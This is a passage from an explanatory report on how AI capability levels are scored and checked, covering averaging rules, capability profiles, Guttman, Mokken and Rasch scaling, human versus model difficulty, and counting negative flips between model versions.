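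| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, so the table illustrates the method and doesn't describe current systems. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, which leaves no room for weaknesses, but below that a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. GPT-5 scored 57% without being able to store any new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with the same defect and still be severely limited, and they recommend reporting all ten results alongside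 the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 30% of the score and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall to 44%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellent results in some areas make up for missing abilities in others. He recalculates the scores with means that penalize unevenness more heavily. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58%, one point above the total in the table. Its geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is 16%, and its harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, is 0%. His preferred measure averages over the whole range of means from harmonic to arithmetic, and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

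The 16% depends on the number used in place of a zero. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaced the zero for long-term memory storage with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a thousandth, the result would have been about 31%. His preferred measure depends partly on the same choice. He also considered a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be 55% instead of 16%. This difference may fairly reflect the importance of memory, but the geometric mean would rise just as much if the zero were for musical rhythm.

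Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This isn't strong support, since percentages on different tests don't share a scale. He rejects a pure minimum, in which the weakest area sets the whole score, because progress anywhere else would leave the score unchanged. The strict rule has a similar drawback, since success at levels 2 to 4 makes no difference after a failure at level 1.

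A compromise is to let the weakest skill count most without letting it decide everything. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, estimated the abilities of six AI systems from about 19,500 benchmark items. Two language models rated how much each item demanded of various mental capabilities, which the researchers then merged into eight. For each capability that an item requires, they calculate a margin m, the system's ability minus the item's demand. A positive margin means that the system has more of the capability than the item needs. They combine the margins with a soft minimum:

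z = −(1/τ) × ln(mean of e^(−τm))

The system's chance of success rises with z. As the setting τ approaches zero, the formula gives the plain average of the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin. Suppose an item requires language and planning, and a system has a margin of +3 on language and −1 on planning. If z alone determines the chance of success, the average predicts a 73% chance and the smallest margin 27%. The soft minimum with τ = 1, which Prunty and colleagues used, predicts 42%. The weakness in planning outweighs the much larger strength in language, but that strength still raises the prediction above 27%.

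Prunty and colleagues chose this setting by simulation. They generated test results for 20 artificial agents with known abilities and checked how well the method recovered those abilities. With τ = 1, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.76 for the capability recovered worst, which was the best worst-case result of any setting they tried. But they used the same formula to generate the results and to analyze them, so the check shows that the method works if real tasks combine skills as the formula assumes. They did not test that assumption and left it to future work.

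They used a different rule to judge how well each system suits a job. They asked 410 workers which capabilities mattered most for their main activities and used the answers as weights in a geometric mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from solving problems to building rapport. They then varied how far strengths could offset weaknesses. On average, almost 12 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first on 17 of the 18 activities. The rule mattered much less than in the invented example because the six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in overall level. The scores compare how well the systems suit an activity but don't show whether any of them is good enough, because the workers rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required.

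### Guarantees need every requirement, alarms need only one

The right rule depends on what someone will do with the level. A guarantee is true only if the system meets every requirement, so the strict rule is the right one for guarantees. The share rule is suitable if the user can tolerate a known number of failures. For example, if a company wants software to read invoices, calculate tax and make payments without supervision, excellent tax calculations don't make up for payments to the wrong account.

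Averages suit work in which failures are easy to spot and about equally serious. An editor who rewrites every bad product description mainly needs to know how many there will be. If readers can't tell which answers are wrong, the average is less useful. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average but hard to use productively if its reliability varies from task to task in ways users can't easily infer. The top-level rule is best for tracking research, where the question is whether any system can yet do most of the tasks at a given level.

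A danger alarm, like the thresholds in safety frameworks, should go off when a system has any one capability on a list. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, and AI that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, as categories that are separate from AGI and could arrive before or after it. In the invented example, suppose one of the level 4 tasks is to break into a well-defended computer network, and the new version passes it. The alarm should go off even though the strict rule puts the system at level 0.

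Chance errors cause the opposite problem for alarms. If each of 20 tests has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a danger, a harmless system has an 18% chance of setting off at least one of them. A developer can follow up with a more careful test, keeping the safeguards in place until it is finished. The delay usually does far less harm than missing a real danger would.

A single dangerous capability may require several skills, such as planning an attack, writing the code and avoiding detection. A system that lacks one of these skills can still be dangerous, because a person or another AI system may supply it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example from economics, with coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers with the reverse scores. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so each person working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team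 with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. The same reasoning applies to misuse, so testers should assess what a system adds to the skills its likely users already have.

### Profiles and partial orders

Instead of choosing a rule to produce a single level, evaluators can report a profile, which gives a separate result for each skill with a measure of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues recommend this for their ten faculties, and Morris and colleagues had already suggested that the documentation for leading models should list their mixture of performance levels. A profile is harder to put in a headline or a contract, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how much reasoning is worth a given amount of memory.

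A single number loses little information if systems that are good at one thing are equally good at everything else. This may be becoming less true of language models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) combined four benchmark scores into one number, weighting them to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. This number accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 to the end of 2025, when reasoning models arrived. However, the later group contained only four models, and leading models were close to the maximum score on some benchmarks, which leaves few real differences to measure. The drop is a reason to check systems' scores on separate abilities, but it is too little evidence to establish a trend.

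Profiles can still support a partial order, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings did. One system dominates another, and so ranks above it, if it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten areas in the table above, so it would rank higher under any set of weights that gives some weight to an area where it improved. In the invented example, neither version dominates the other, because the old one is better at level 1 and the new one is better at levels 2 and 4.

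*PerfArena* (2026) compares 13 models by how efficiently the programs they write use time, energy and memory. Because small differences could be noise, it counts only statistically significant ones. On one of its two test sets, GPT-6 Astra dominates 11 of the other 12 models and ties with Claude Opus 5.5. On the other, it also dominates Opus 5.5, but only because its programs have lower peak memory use. *PerfArena* then sorts the models into levels, and level 1 contains the models that no other model dominates. These levels depend on which models are compared, so an unchanged model can drop from level 1 to level 2 when a competitor releases a better one.

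Treating small differences as ties also means that two systems can each tie with a third but not with each other. Suppose three systems score 70, 72 and 74 on a skill, and any gap of less than three points counts as a tie. The second ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first. For this reason, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) uses exact scores to decide which system dominates, and reports uncertainty separately. But with exact scores, a difference that means little can leave two systems unranked. In the workplace study, Gemini 3.1 Pro suited every activity best, but it doesn't dominate Gemini 3 Flash because it scored 4.90 on integrating information and controlling attention and effort, while Flash scored 5.06. That gap is smaller than the typical uncertainty of the estimates.

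Users can often resolve such cases by comparing only the skills they need. A customer who uses none of the level 1 tasks in the invented example can ignore that level, and the new version dominates the old one on the rest. A customer whose business depends on the one level 1 task the new version fails should keep the old version, whatever the totals.

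## Checking whether the levels form a cumulative order

Testers can tell whether a scale is cumulative only from how real systems perform. Social scientists have checked questionnaires and school exams for the same property since the 1940s, and their methods also work for AI. To use them, testers need a table showing which tasks each system passed, with a row for each system and a column for each task. To check whole levels instead of single tasks, they first need a pass mark for each level.

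### Counting the exceptions

The American sociologist Louis Guttman set out the idea of a cumulative scale in 1944. On a perfect Guttman scale, the total score determines every individual result. With four tasks ordered from easiest to hardest, and 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the only possible patterns are 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111.

In this invented example, five models attempt four tasks.

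| Model | A | B | C | D | Score | Results the score predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1110 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1110 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1111 |
| Models that passed | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | | |

Model 4 is the only exception. Its score predicts passes on A, B and C, but it failed B and passed D, which makes two errors. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is the share of results that the scores predict correctly:

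reproducibility = 1 − errors / all results = 1 − 2/20 = 0.90

The usual cutoff is 0.90, so the scale just passes.

The result depends on how testers count errors. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) points out that Guttman arranged the rows and columns in whatever order produced the fewest errors, whereas later software treated systems with the same score alike. By Guttman's method, Model 4 could be placed next to Model 5. Its failure on B would then be the only error, and the coefficient would be 0.95.

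A bigger problem is that reproducibility can be high even when the scale is meaningless. Every model passed task A, so A could not produce an error, but its five results still count toward the 20. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching sheet from California State University, Northridge, corrects for this by comparing reproducibility with the accuracy of guessing the most common result on each task. In the invented example, those guesses are right 70% of the time. The scale improves on this by 20 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 67%, which is above a common cutoff of 60%.

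A stricter baseline is the reproducibility that chance alone would produce. Kenny (1977) suggested two ways to estimate it in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*. The simpler one treats the items as independent. Suppose every model had a 100% chance of passing A, 60% for B, 60% for C and 40% for D, regardless of how it did on the other tasks. Reproducibility would average 0.80, so 0.90 is only halfway between the chance level and perfect reproducibility.

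### Comparing the errors with chance

The psychologist Jane Loevinger built the comparison with chance into her coefficient H in 1947, and the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken later based a method called Mokken scaling on it. H is calculated from pairs of tasks. An error occurs when a model fails the easier task of a pair and passes the harder one. The number of errors expected by chance is the number of models, times the share that fail the easier task, times the share that pass the harder one.

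| Pair of tasks | Errors observed | Errors expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C or D | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B and D | 1 | 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| C and D | 0 | 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 |

H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors = 1 − 2/2.8 = 0.29

H is 1 if there are no errors and 0 if there are as many as chance would produce. The scale met Guttman's cutoff but narrowly misses Mokken's minimum of 0.3. This is because Guttman's coefficient compares the two errors with all 20 results, while H compares them with the 2.8 errors that chance would produce.

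Researchers often describe a scale as weak if H is below 0.4 and strong if it is above 0.5, as in *Promoting Health via mHealth Applications Using a French Version of the Mobile App Rating Scale* (2024). They can also calculate H for each item. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports item values between 0.42 and 0.64 for a questionnaire about people's reliance on chatbots. In the invented example, H is 0.50 for task C, 0.38 for D and 0 for B, so B is the task that doesn't fit.

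Five models are too few to establish whether the levels form a cumulative order. Randomly reassigning the passes among the models, while keeping the number of passes on each task the same, would produce two errors or fewer 39% of the time. A single result can also change the conclusion. If Model 4 had failed D, H would have been 0.50.

### Models that expect exceptions

A capable system sometimes fails an easy task by bad luck, and a perfect Guttman scale has no room for that. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that does. It gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, on the same scale:

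P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

The Rasch model also predicts how often exceptions occur. If a system passes exactly one of two tasks whose difficulties differ by d, the chance that it passed the harder one is 1 / (1 + e^d), regardless of its ability θ, which cancels out. That chance is 27% for a gap of one unit, 12% for two and about 2% for four. Neighboring levels that are close in difficulty will therefore produce many exceptions even if their order is right.

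The Rasch model belongs to a family called item response theory, whose other models describe each task in more detail. Many add discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The exponent then becomes −a(θ − b). Tasks that differ in discrimination may not have a single order of difficulty. Suppose task X has a = 2 and b = 1, while task Y has a = 0.5 and b = 0. A system with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of passing X and a 50% chance of passing Y, so X is harder. For a system with an ability of 2, the chances are 88% and 73%, so Y is harder. If a designer put Y at level 1 and X at level 2, the order would be right for weak systems but wrong for strong ones.

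In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) use two further numbers for each item. One is the chance of passing by guessing, which is 25% for a random choice among four options. The other is the highest chance of passing that even a very able system can have, which may be well below 100% if the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. Both can produce exceptions unrelated to the order of the skills. The researchers fitted this model to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. Items that easy for the best models reveal little about the order of skills at the top of a scale.

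The mix of systems in the sample also affects the coefficients. In simulations of results that fit the Rasch model, Linacre found that a reproducibility of 0.90 implied a wide spread of ability. Very weak systems usually fail both tasks in a pair and very strong ones usually pass both, so neither group produces many exceptions. For example, with difficulties of −1 and 1, a system of ability 0 has a 7% chance of failing the easier task and passing the harder one. At ability 4, the chance is 0.6%. Linacre concluded that such coefficients are of little use for judging data quality. They may still be useful to buyers, who can be hurt by a failure on an easy task whatever its cause. But a coefficient from a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available is of little help in comparing the three or four models on a buyer's shortlist.

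### Skills that are only partly ordered

Some skills have no natural order, so more data won't put them on one scale. A student must learn to count before learning to add fractions or read a bar chart, but can learn those two in either order. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne began developing knowledge space theory for such cases in 1985. It lists the sets of tasks that a student might have mastered, called knowledge states, instead of giving the student a score. The list must include the empty set, the full set, and the union of any two sets on it.

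The five models in the invented example fit such a space exactly if A comes before B and C, C comes before D, and B has no fixed place relative to C or D. These rules allow seven states:

- nothing
- A
- A and B
- A and C
- A, B and C
- A, C and D
- all four tasks

A cumulative order would allow only five states, compared with 16 if there were no order. Model 4, which is the exception on Guttman's scale, is in the sixth state.

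Such a structure can reduce testing even though it isn't a single scale. If a system passes D, a tester can infer that it passes A and C, but must still test B. The educational program ALEKS uses the same idea to assess what a student knows without asking about everything. But the more states a space allows, the harder it is to prove wrong, and with enough states it would fit any results. Testers should therefore choose the prerequisites before testing or check them on new systems. They should also allow for lucky guesses and careless errors.

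### Hard questions that models find easier

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models' successes followed the order of difficulty by comparing several generations of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models failed more often on tasks that people found harder, but the study found no level of difficulty low enough for the models to stop making errors.

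*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024) measured how often a model that solved a hard question also solved an easier one paired with it. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 92.2%, so it failed the easier question in about one case out of 13. A person would theoretically score 100%, apart from careless mistakes. Every model did better on this measure than on the easy questions as a whole, so a model that solved a hard question was more likely to solve its easier partner. But for a model that solved 90% of the easy questions, a score of 92% would be only slightly above the 90% expected if the two results were unrelated. These models are now more than two years old, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

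More recent work has found that difficulty labels are often part of the problem. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which an expert had labeled easy, medium or hard according to the number of reasoning steps they required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models, the first three in this table.

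| Model | Easy (160 questions) | Medium (182) | Hard (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |

Llama 3.3 went in the opposite direction. Pall's explanation is that hard questions drew on several documents but stated their clues openly, while medium ones often depended on a single subtle clause. The count of three may include some small reversals that are noise, because each model's accuracy on the 64 hard questions has a standard error of roughly four to six points. Pall attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline to the scoring, which compared answers with a reference text and could reject correct answers written in a different form.

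The same kinds of question tended to be hard for all the models. On average, they got 92% right when asked whether two passages contradicted each other, 84% when interpreting a rule, 78% when reasoning about dates and 67% when doing calculations. Agreement between the 12 models' rankings of these four tasks was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The contradiction score overstates the models' ability, since "no" was the right answer to 53 of the 62 questions. Even so, the results suggest that the tasks had a fairly consistent order of difficulty, which differed from the order implied by the labels.

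Falling accuracy is a weaker condition than a cumulative order. A model that scores 90% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones still fails a tenth of the easy ones, and some of these may test skills that the hard questions appear to build on. Testers need the result for each question to check this.

The steps of a rating scale can be out of order too. This matters for AI levels because testers often ask a language model to grade another system's work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models to rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, most of which had five possible answers. They used a version of the Rasch model that estimates a threshold for each step up, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". The thresholds should rise from step to step, and they did for some questions, such as whether a comment was respectful, but they had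 no overall order for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. If two neighboring thresholds are reversed, the answer between them is never the most likely one for any comment. The language models agreed closely with one another on the violence question even though its steps were out of order, so agreement between graders does not establish that a scale works.

### Difficulty for people and for models

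Designers usually order levels by what people find difficult, because they know more about people than about models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, checked how well this order fits language models. They gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They already knew how hard each question was for real students. They used a Rasch model to estimate how hard each one was for the language models, then compared the two. The rank correlations ranged from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.39 for SAT mathematics, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

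Most of the mismatch came from questions that were hard for people but easy for models. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Questions from the easiest third that most models failed made up at most 1.3% of any test. The mismatch is therefore less of a problem for cumulative scales than the correlations suggest. The low correlation for the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect, since at least 90% of the models solved three-quarters of all its questions, which leaves few differences to rank. But combining results from 21 models can hide gaps in individual ones. If 15 models pass a question and six fail it, it doesn't count as a question most models failed, even though a customer may be using one of the six.

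Human difficulty ratings are a better guide to what models find difficult in competition mathematics. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted an item response model to the results of 140 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems that people had sorted into five levels. The median difficulty for models generally rose with the human level, with exceptions that included level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. Difficulty also varied more within the higher levels, so a level 5 label is less useful than a level 1 label for predicting how a model will do on a particular problem.

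This relationship did not appear in another task, grading children's short written answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded answers to ten questions. How hard an answer was for experts to grade had no measurable effect on how well the models did, and some of the easiest questions for people were the hardest for models. Ten questions is a small sample, but these results give little support for putting grading at a low level because teachers find it easy.

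Even the order of difficulty for models may not carry over from one setting to another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of the same questions in different languages. The rank correlations between their difficulties averaged about 0.50 for school mathematics and 0.52 for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. A scale that is cumulative in English therefore needs a separate check in any other language where people will rely on it.

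### Levels for what a task demands

Defining difficulty by what a task requires avoids depending on either human or model results. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rating guides, each covering one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, modeling other people's minds or knowledge of a field. Level 0 means that a task makes no such demand, and the levels rise from 1 to "5 or above". A question about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for modeling minds but level 0 for arithmetic. The researchers used language models to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks with these guides, then estimated each system's ability on each scale from how its success changed with the level of demand.

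These profiles can explain why a system fails a task that looks easy. In one of their examples, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. It should be able to pass a task that demands 1, 2, 4 and 1, even though those demands total eight and the first task's total only five. If the demands were added into a single scale, the system would seem to pass a harder task and fail an easier one, but this inconsistency disappears when the four scales are kept separate.

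The guides also separate real demands from features that only make a test harder to pass. For example, an item might contain ten simple additions and count as correct only if all ten are right. It requires no more arithmetic skill than a single addition, but a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass it only about 60% of the time. If level 3 items were mostly bundles of level 1 tasks, a scale could look cumulative even if its higher levels tested no new skill.

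Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 language models and found that the demand ratings predicted success on individual items from unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that worked directly from the items' text. A task's ratings also stay the same when new models arrive, unlike difficulty estimates based on a particular group of models. The workplace study in the previous section used similar ratings. However, a level on one of these scales describes only what a task requires. Researchers can check whether a system that handles level 4 reasoning also handles level 2 reasoning by measuring its success rate at each level.

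### One general factor or several

Cumulative scales would be much easier to build if a single underlying ability, which psychologists call a general factor, explained most of the differences between systems. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, give a reason to expect a general factor in language models. These models all learn first by predicting text from the internet, and this shared training may matter more than what developers add later.

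The largest recent analysis, Paquin and Jain's *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), partly supports this view. It used the results of 1,000 open-weight models on MMLU's 14,042 questions to estimate one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics and another for all other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, which is close to a single factor, but treating them as separate predicted the models' answers to new questions better than combining them. The distinction also affects which models someone would choose, since about 22% of the top 50 by total score are not among the 50 best at science and mathematics. Paquin and Jain recommend reporting the two results separately.

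The general factor is weaker in smaller samples of stronger models. In the analysis described in the previous section, Krakauer found that a single number explained less of the variation among newer models than among older ones. In the study of financial regulation, Pall found no significant correlation between the models' scores on any two of the four kinds of question. But with only 12 models, such a test would detect just the strong correlations.

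The range of models probably explains much of the difference. Paquin and Jain's models had between 3.2 million and more than 180 billion parameters. In a group that varied, scores on almost any two tests will correlate, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children aged 3 to 15 but hardly do among 10-year-olds. The 1,000 models also included many near-copies, with only 50 combinations of model family and size. A strong general factor in that sample is good evidence that large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything, but poor evidence that the best model at mathematics this month is also the best at history.

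Even a general factor would not be enough to make a scale cumulative. It ranks the systems, but a cumulative scale also needs the tasks to have the same order of difficulty for every system. Tasks X and Y from the earlier example depend on a single ability, but their order reverses between weak and strong systems.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Education researchers spent decades on a similar problem. In 1956, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues sorted learning goals into six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They presented the levels as cumulative, meaning that a student who could analyze a text could also understand it and recall its facts. Teachers adopted the scale long before anyone had properly tested whether the levels were cumulative.

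Tests of whether the levels of Bloom's taxonomy form a cumulative order were inconclusive. Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, found that the lower levels formed a chain, while the upper ones split into two branches. Some of the links between levels also weakened once the researchers controlled for students' general ability. Good students did well at every level, which could make the levels appear to build on one another. Hill and McGaw (1981), in *Testing the Simplex Assumption Underlying Bloom's Taxonomy*, used data from an earlier experiment and found more support for a cumulative order, but only after dropping the knowledge level. A 2001 revision of the taxonomy swapped the top two levels and allowed the levels to overlap.

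General ability creates the same difficulty for designers of AI scales. If bigger models do better at everything, results at level 2 will predict results at level 3 even if neither skill depends on the other. Testers can guard against this by comparing models of similar overall strength. If the level 3 skill builds on the level 2 skill, the models in that group that fail level 2 should still do worse at level 3.

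### What to do when the check fails

Before changing a scale, testers should make sure that the exceptions are real. A system may have failed a task through bad luck, which repeating the task can rule out, or the item itself may be faulty. Hardy and colleagues developed a method for finding faulty items, inspired by Loevinger's H. For each pair of items, they calculate how well success on one predicts success on the other, assuming that the chance of success on the second never falls as the result on the first improves. They then average the results for each item, counting a pair as negative if systems that pass one item tend to fail the other. An item with a low or negative average may have a wrong answer key. On three AI benchmarks, the method ranked a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one 86% to 91% of the time. It doesn't show why an item has a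 low or negative average, so a person still has to check. It may also flag good items if a test measures several abilities, in which case Hardy and colleagues recommend applying it to each topic separately.

If the exceptions remain, the simplest repair is to reorder the levels. This works when the systems' results all fit a single order that differs from the designer's. The four kinds of question about financial regulation are a good candidate for reordering. Reordering can't help when different systems' results require different orders. In the invented example, Model 2 passes B but not C, and Model 4 passes C but not B, so either order leaves an exception.

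Splitting the scale works better there. Without task B, the five models' results on A, C and D are perfectly cumulative, and B can go on a scale of its own. But testers who look for the best split after seeing the results will often find one that fits by chance. If each task's passes were randomly assigned to the same number of models as before, C and D would still form a perfect cumulative order 30% of the time, so the new scale needs to be checked on models that weren't used to design it.

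Merging levels makes sense when two steps are too close to separate. If B and C became one level that a system could reach by passing either, the example would also be cumulative, with Model 1 at the first level, Models 2 and 3 at the second, and Models 4 and 5 at the third. But a reader could no longer tell which of the two tasks a second-level system can do. The creators of the hate speech questions similarly reduced the five answers about genocide to two after finding that people didn't use the five consistently. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the questions with a single reversed step would probably work for language models after merging one or two neighboring answers.

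If none of these repairs works on new systems, the skills probably don't belong on one scale, and a profile describes them more accurately. An organization that needs levels for a contract or a safety rule can still use a strictly nested scale, but its testers would have to run every lower level's tests each time, even those that seem too easy.

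## Comparing two versions item by item

Testers have to compare the two versions' results item by item to find negative flips, which average scores don't show. They run both versions several times on the same items, with the same prompts and settings, and count the items on which the results differ. They then test whether the difference could be due to chance and break it down by skill.

### Fixing the test

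Both versions need the same questions, instructions, tools and limits, and the same program must grade their answers. Otherwise a flip may come from the test instead of the model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule that picks out the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on exactly the same output.

Length limits can also create false regressions. Sheng and Lu capped GSM8K answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and excluded any answer that reached the cap, because a grader would have marked it wrong for being cut off. Without this exclusion, a new version that writes longer explanations could seem to have lost skills.

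The software that runs a model can also affect its score. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared models with compressed or faster copies of themselves, which raises the same statistical questions as comparing two versions. One compressed Llama model scored 18%, while the original scored 57%. The researchers suspected a software bug because the drop was much smaller when they ran the same compressed model in another program.

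Testers need several runs because results vary even when nothing has changed. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but tiny rounding errors can still change its answer. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice at this setting, 1.3% of the results on 25,282 items flipped. Changing the software, the number of chips or the type of chip raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%.

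Retraining a model produces more flips than rerunning it. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, trained the language model BERT for four language tasks, then retrained it with different random starting values. Between 2.3% and 4.2% of items were negative flips, while average accuracy changed by less than one point. Testers can get a baseline by running the old version twice and counting the flips between runs.

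### Counting the flips

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice items with four options each. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 820. This table compares their results item by item.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

There are 60 negative flips and 80 positive flips, which give two different measures of change:

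net change = (positive flips − negative flips) / all items = (80 − 60) / 1,000 = 2%

churn = (positive flips + negative flips) / all items = (80 + 60) / 1,000 = 14%

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) uses the same two measures, as counts instead of shares, to compare prompt revisions. They are just as useful for model versions, because a net change of 2% could also come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones.

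Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Xie and colleagues divide by all items, which gives 60/1,000 = 6%. Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old version got right, which gives 60/800 = 7.5%. A customer who is happy with the old version will probably care more about the 7.5%, since it is the chance that something that worked before now fails. The two rates differ much more when the old version is weak. If it had got only 200 items right, 60 negative flips would still be 6% of all items but 30% of the items it got right. Rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

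Churn can be high even when average accuracy doesn't change. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median churn was 12%, more than five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they still differed on individual items. In the most extreme case, out of 198 items, the compressed model failed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had failed.

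Human graders can skip every item on which both versions gave the same final answer. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) scores each item as +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. Two identical answers therefore always score 0, whether or not they are correct.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some flips on multiple-choice tests come from guessing. If two programs choose at random between two options, 25% of the items will be negative flips, even though neither program knew any of the answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that needs only the two accuracy scores and the number of options.

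They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. A guess is then right one time in k, so there should be one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. If a is the model's accuracy, the share of items it got right by luck is:

lucky guesses = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

The old version in the example got 20% of the items wrong, so it should have guessed another 0.20/3 = 6.7% correctly. A lucky guess becomes a negative flip if the new version gets the same item wrong. The new version gets 18% of all items wrong, and Harmon and colleagues assume that this rate also applies to the old version's lucky guesses:

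negative flips from guessing = (1 − a_old) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_new) = 0.067 × 0.18 = 1.2%

Subtracting this 1.2% from the measured 6% leaves 4.8%, or 48 items instead of 60. The same correction lowers the positive flips from 8% to 6.8%, so the net change is still 2%.

The correction may well be too small, because the two versions often have to guess on the same questions. Under the same guessing model, the old version guessed on about 267 items and the new one on 240. If all 240 were among the 267, the new version would fail about 45 of the old version's 67 lucky guesses rather than 12, and only about 15 of the 60 negative flips would be real losses. The correction could instead be too large if both versions tend to guess the same option, since a lucky answer would then usually stay right.

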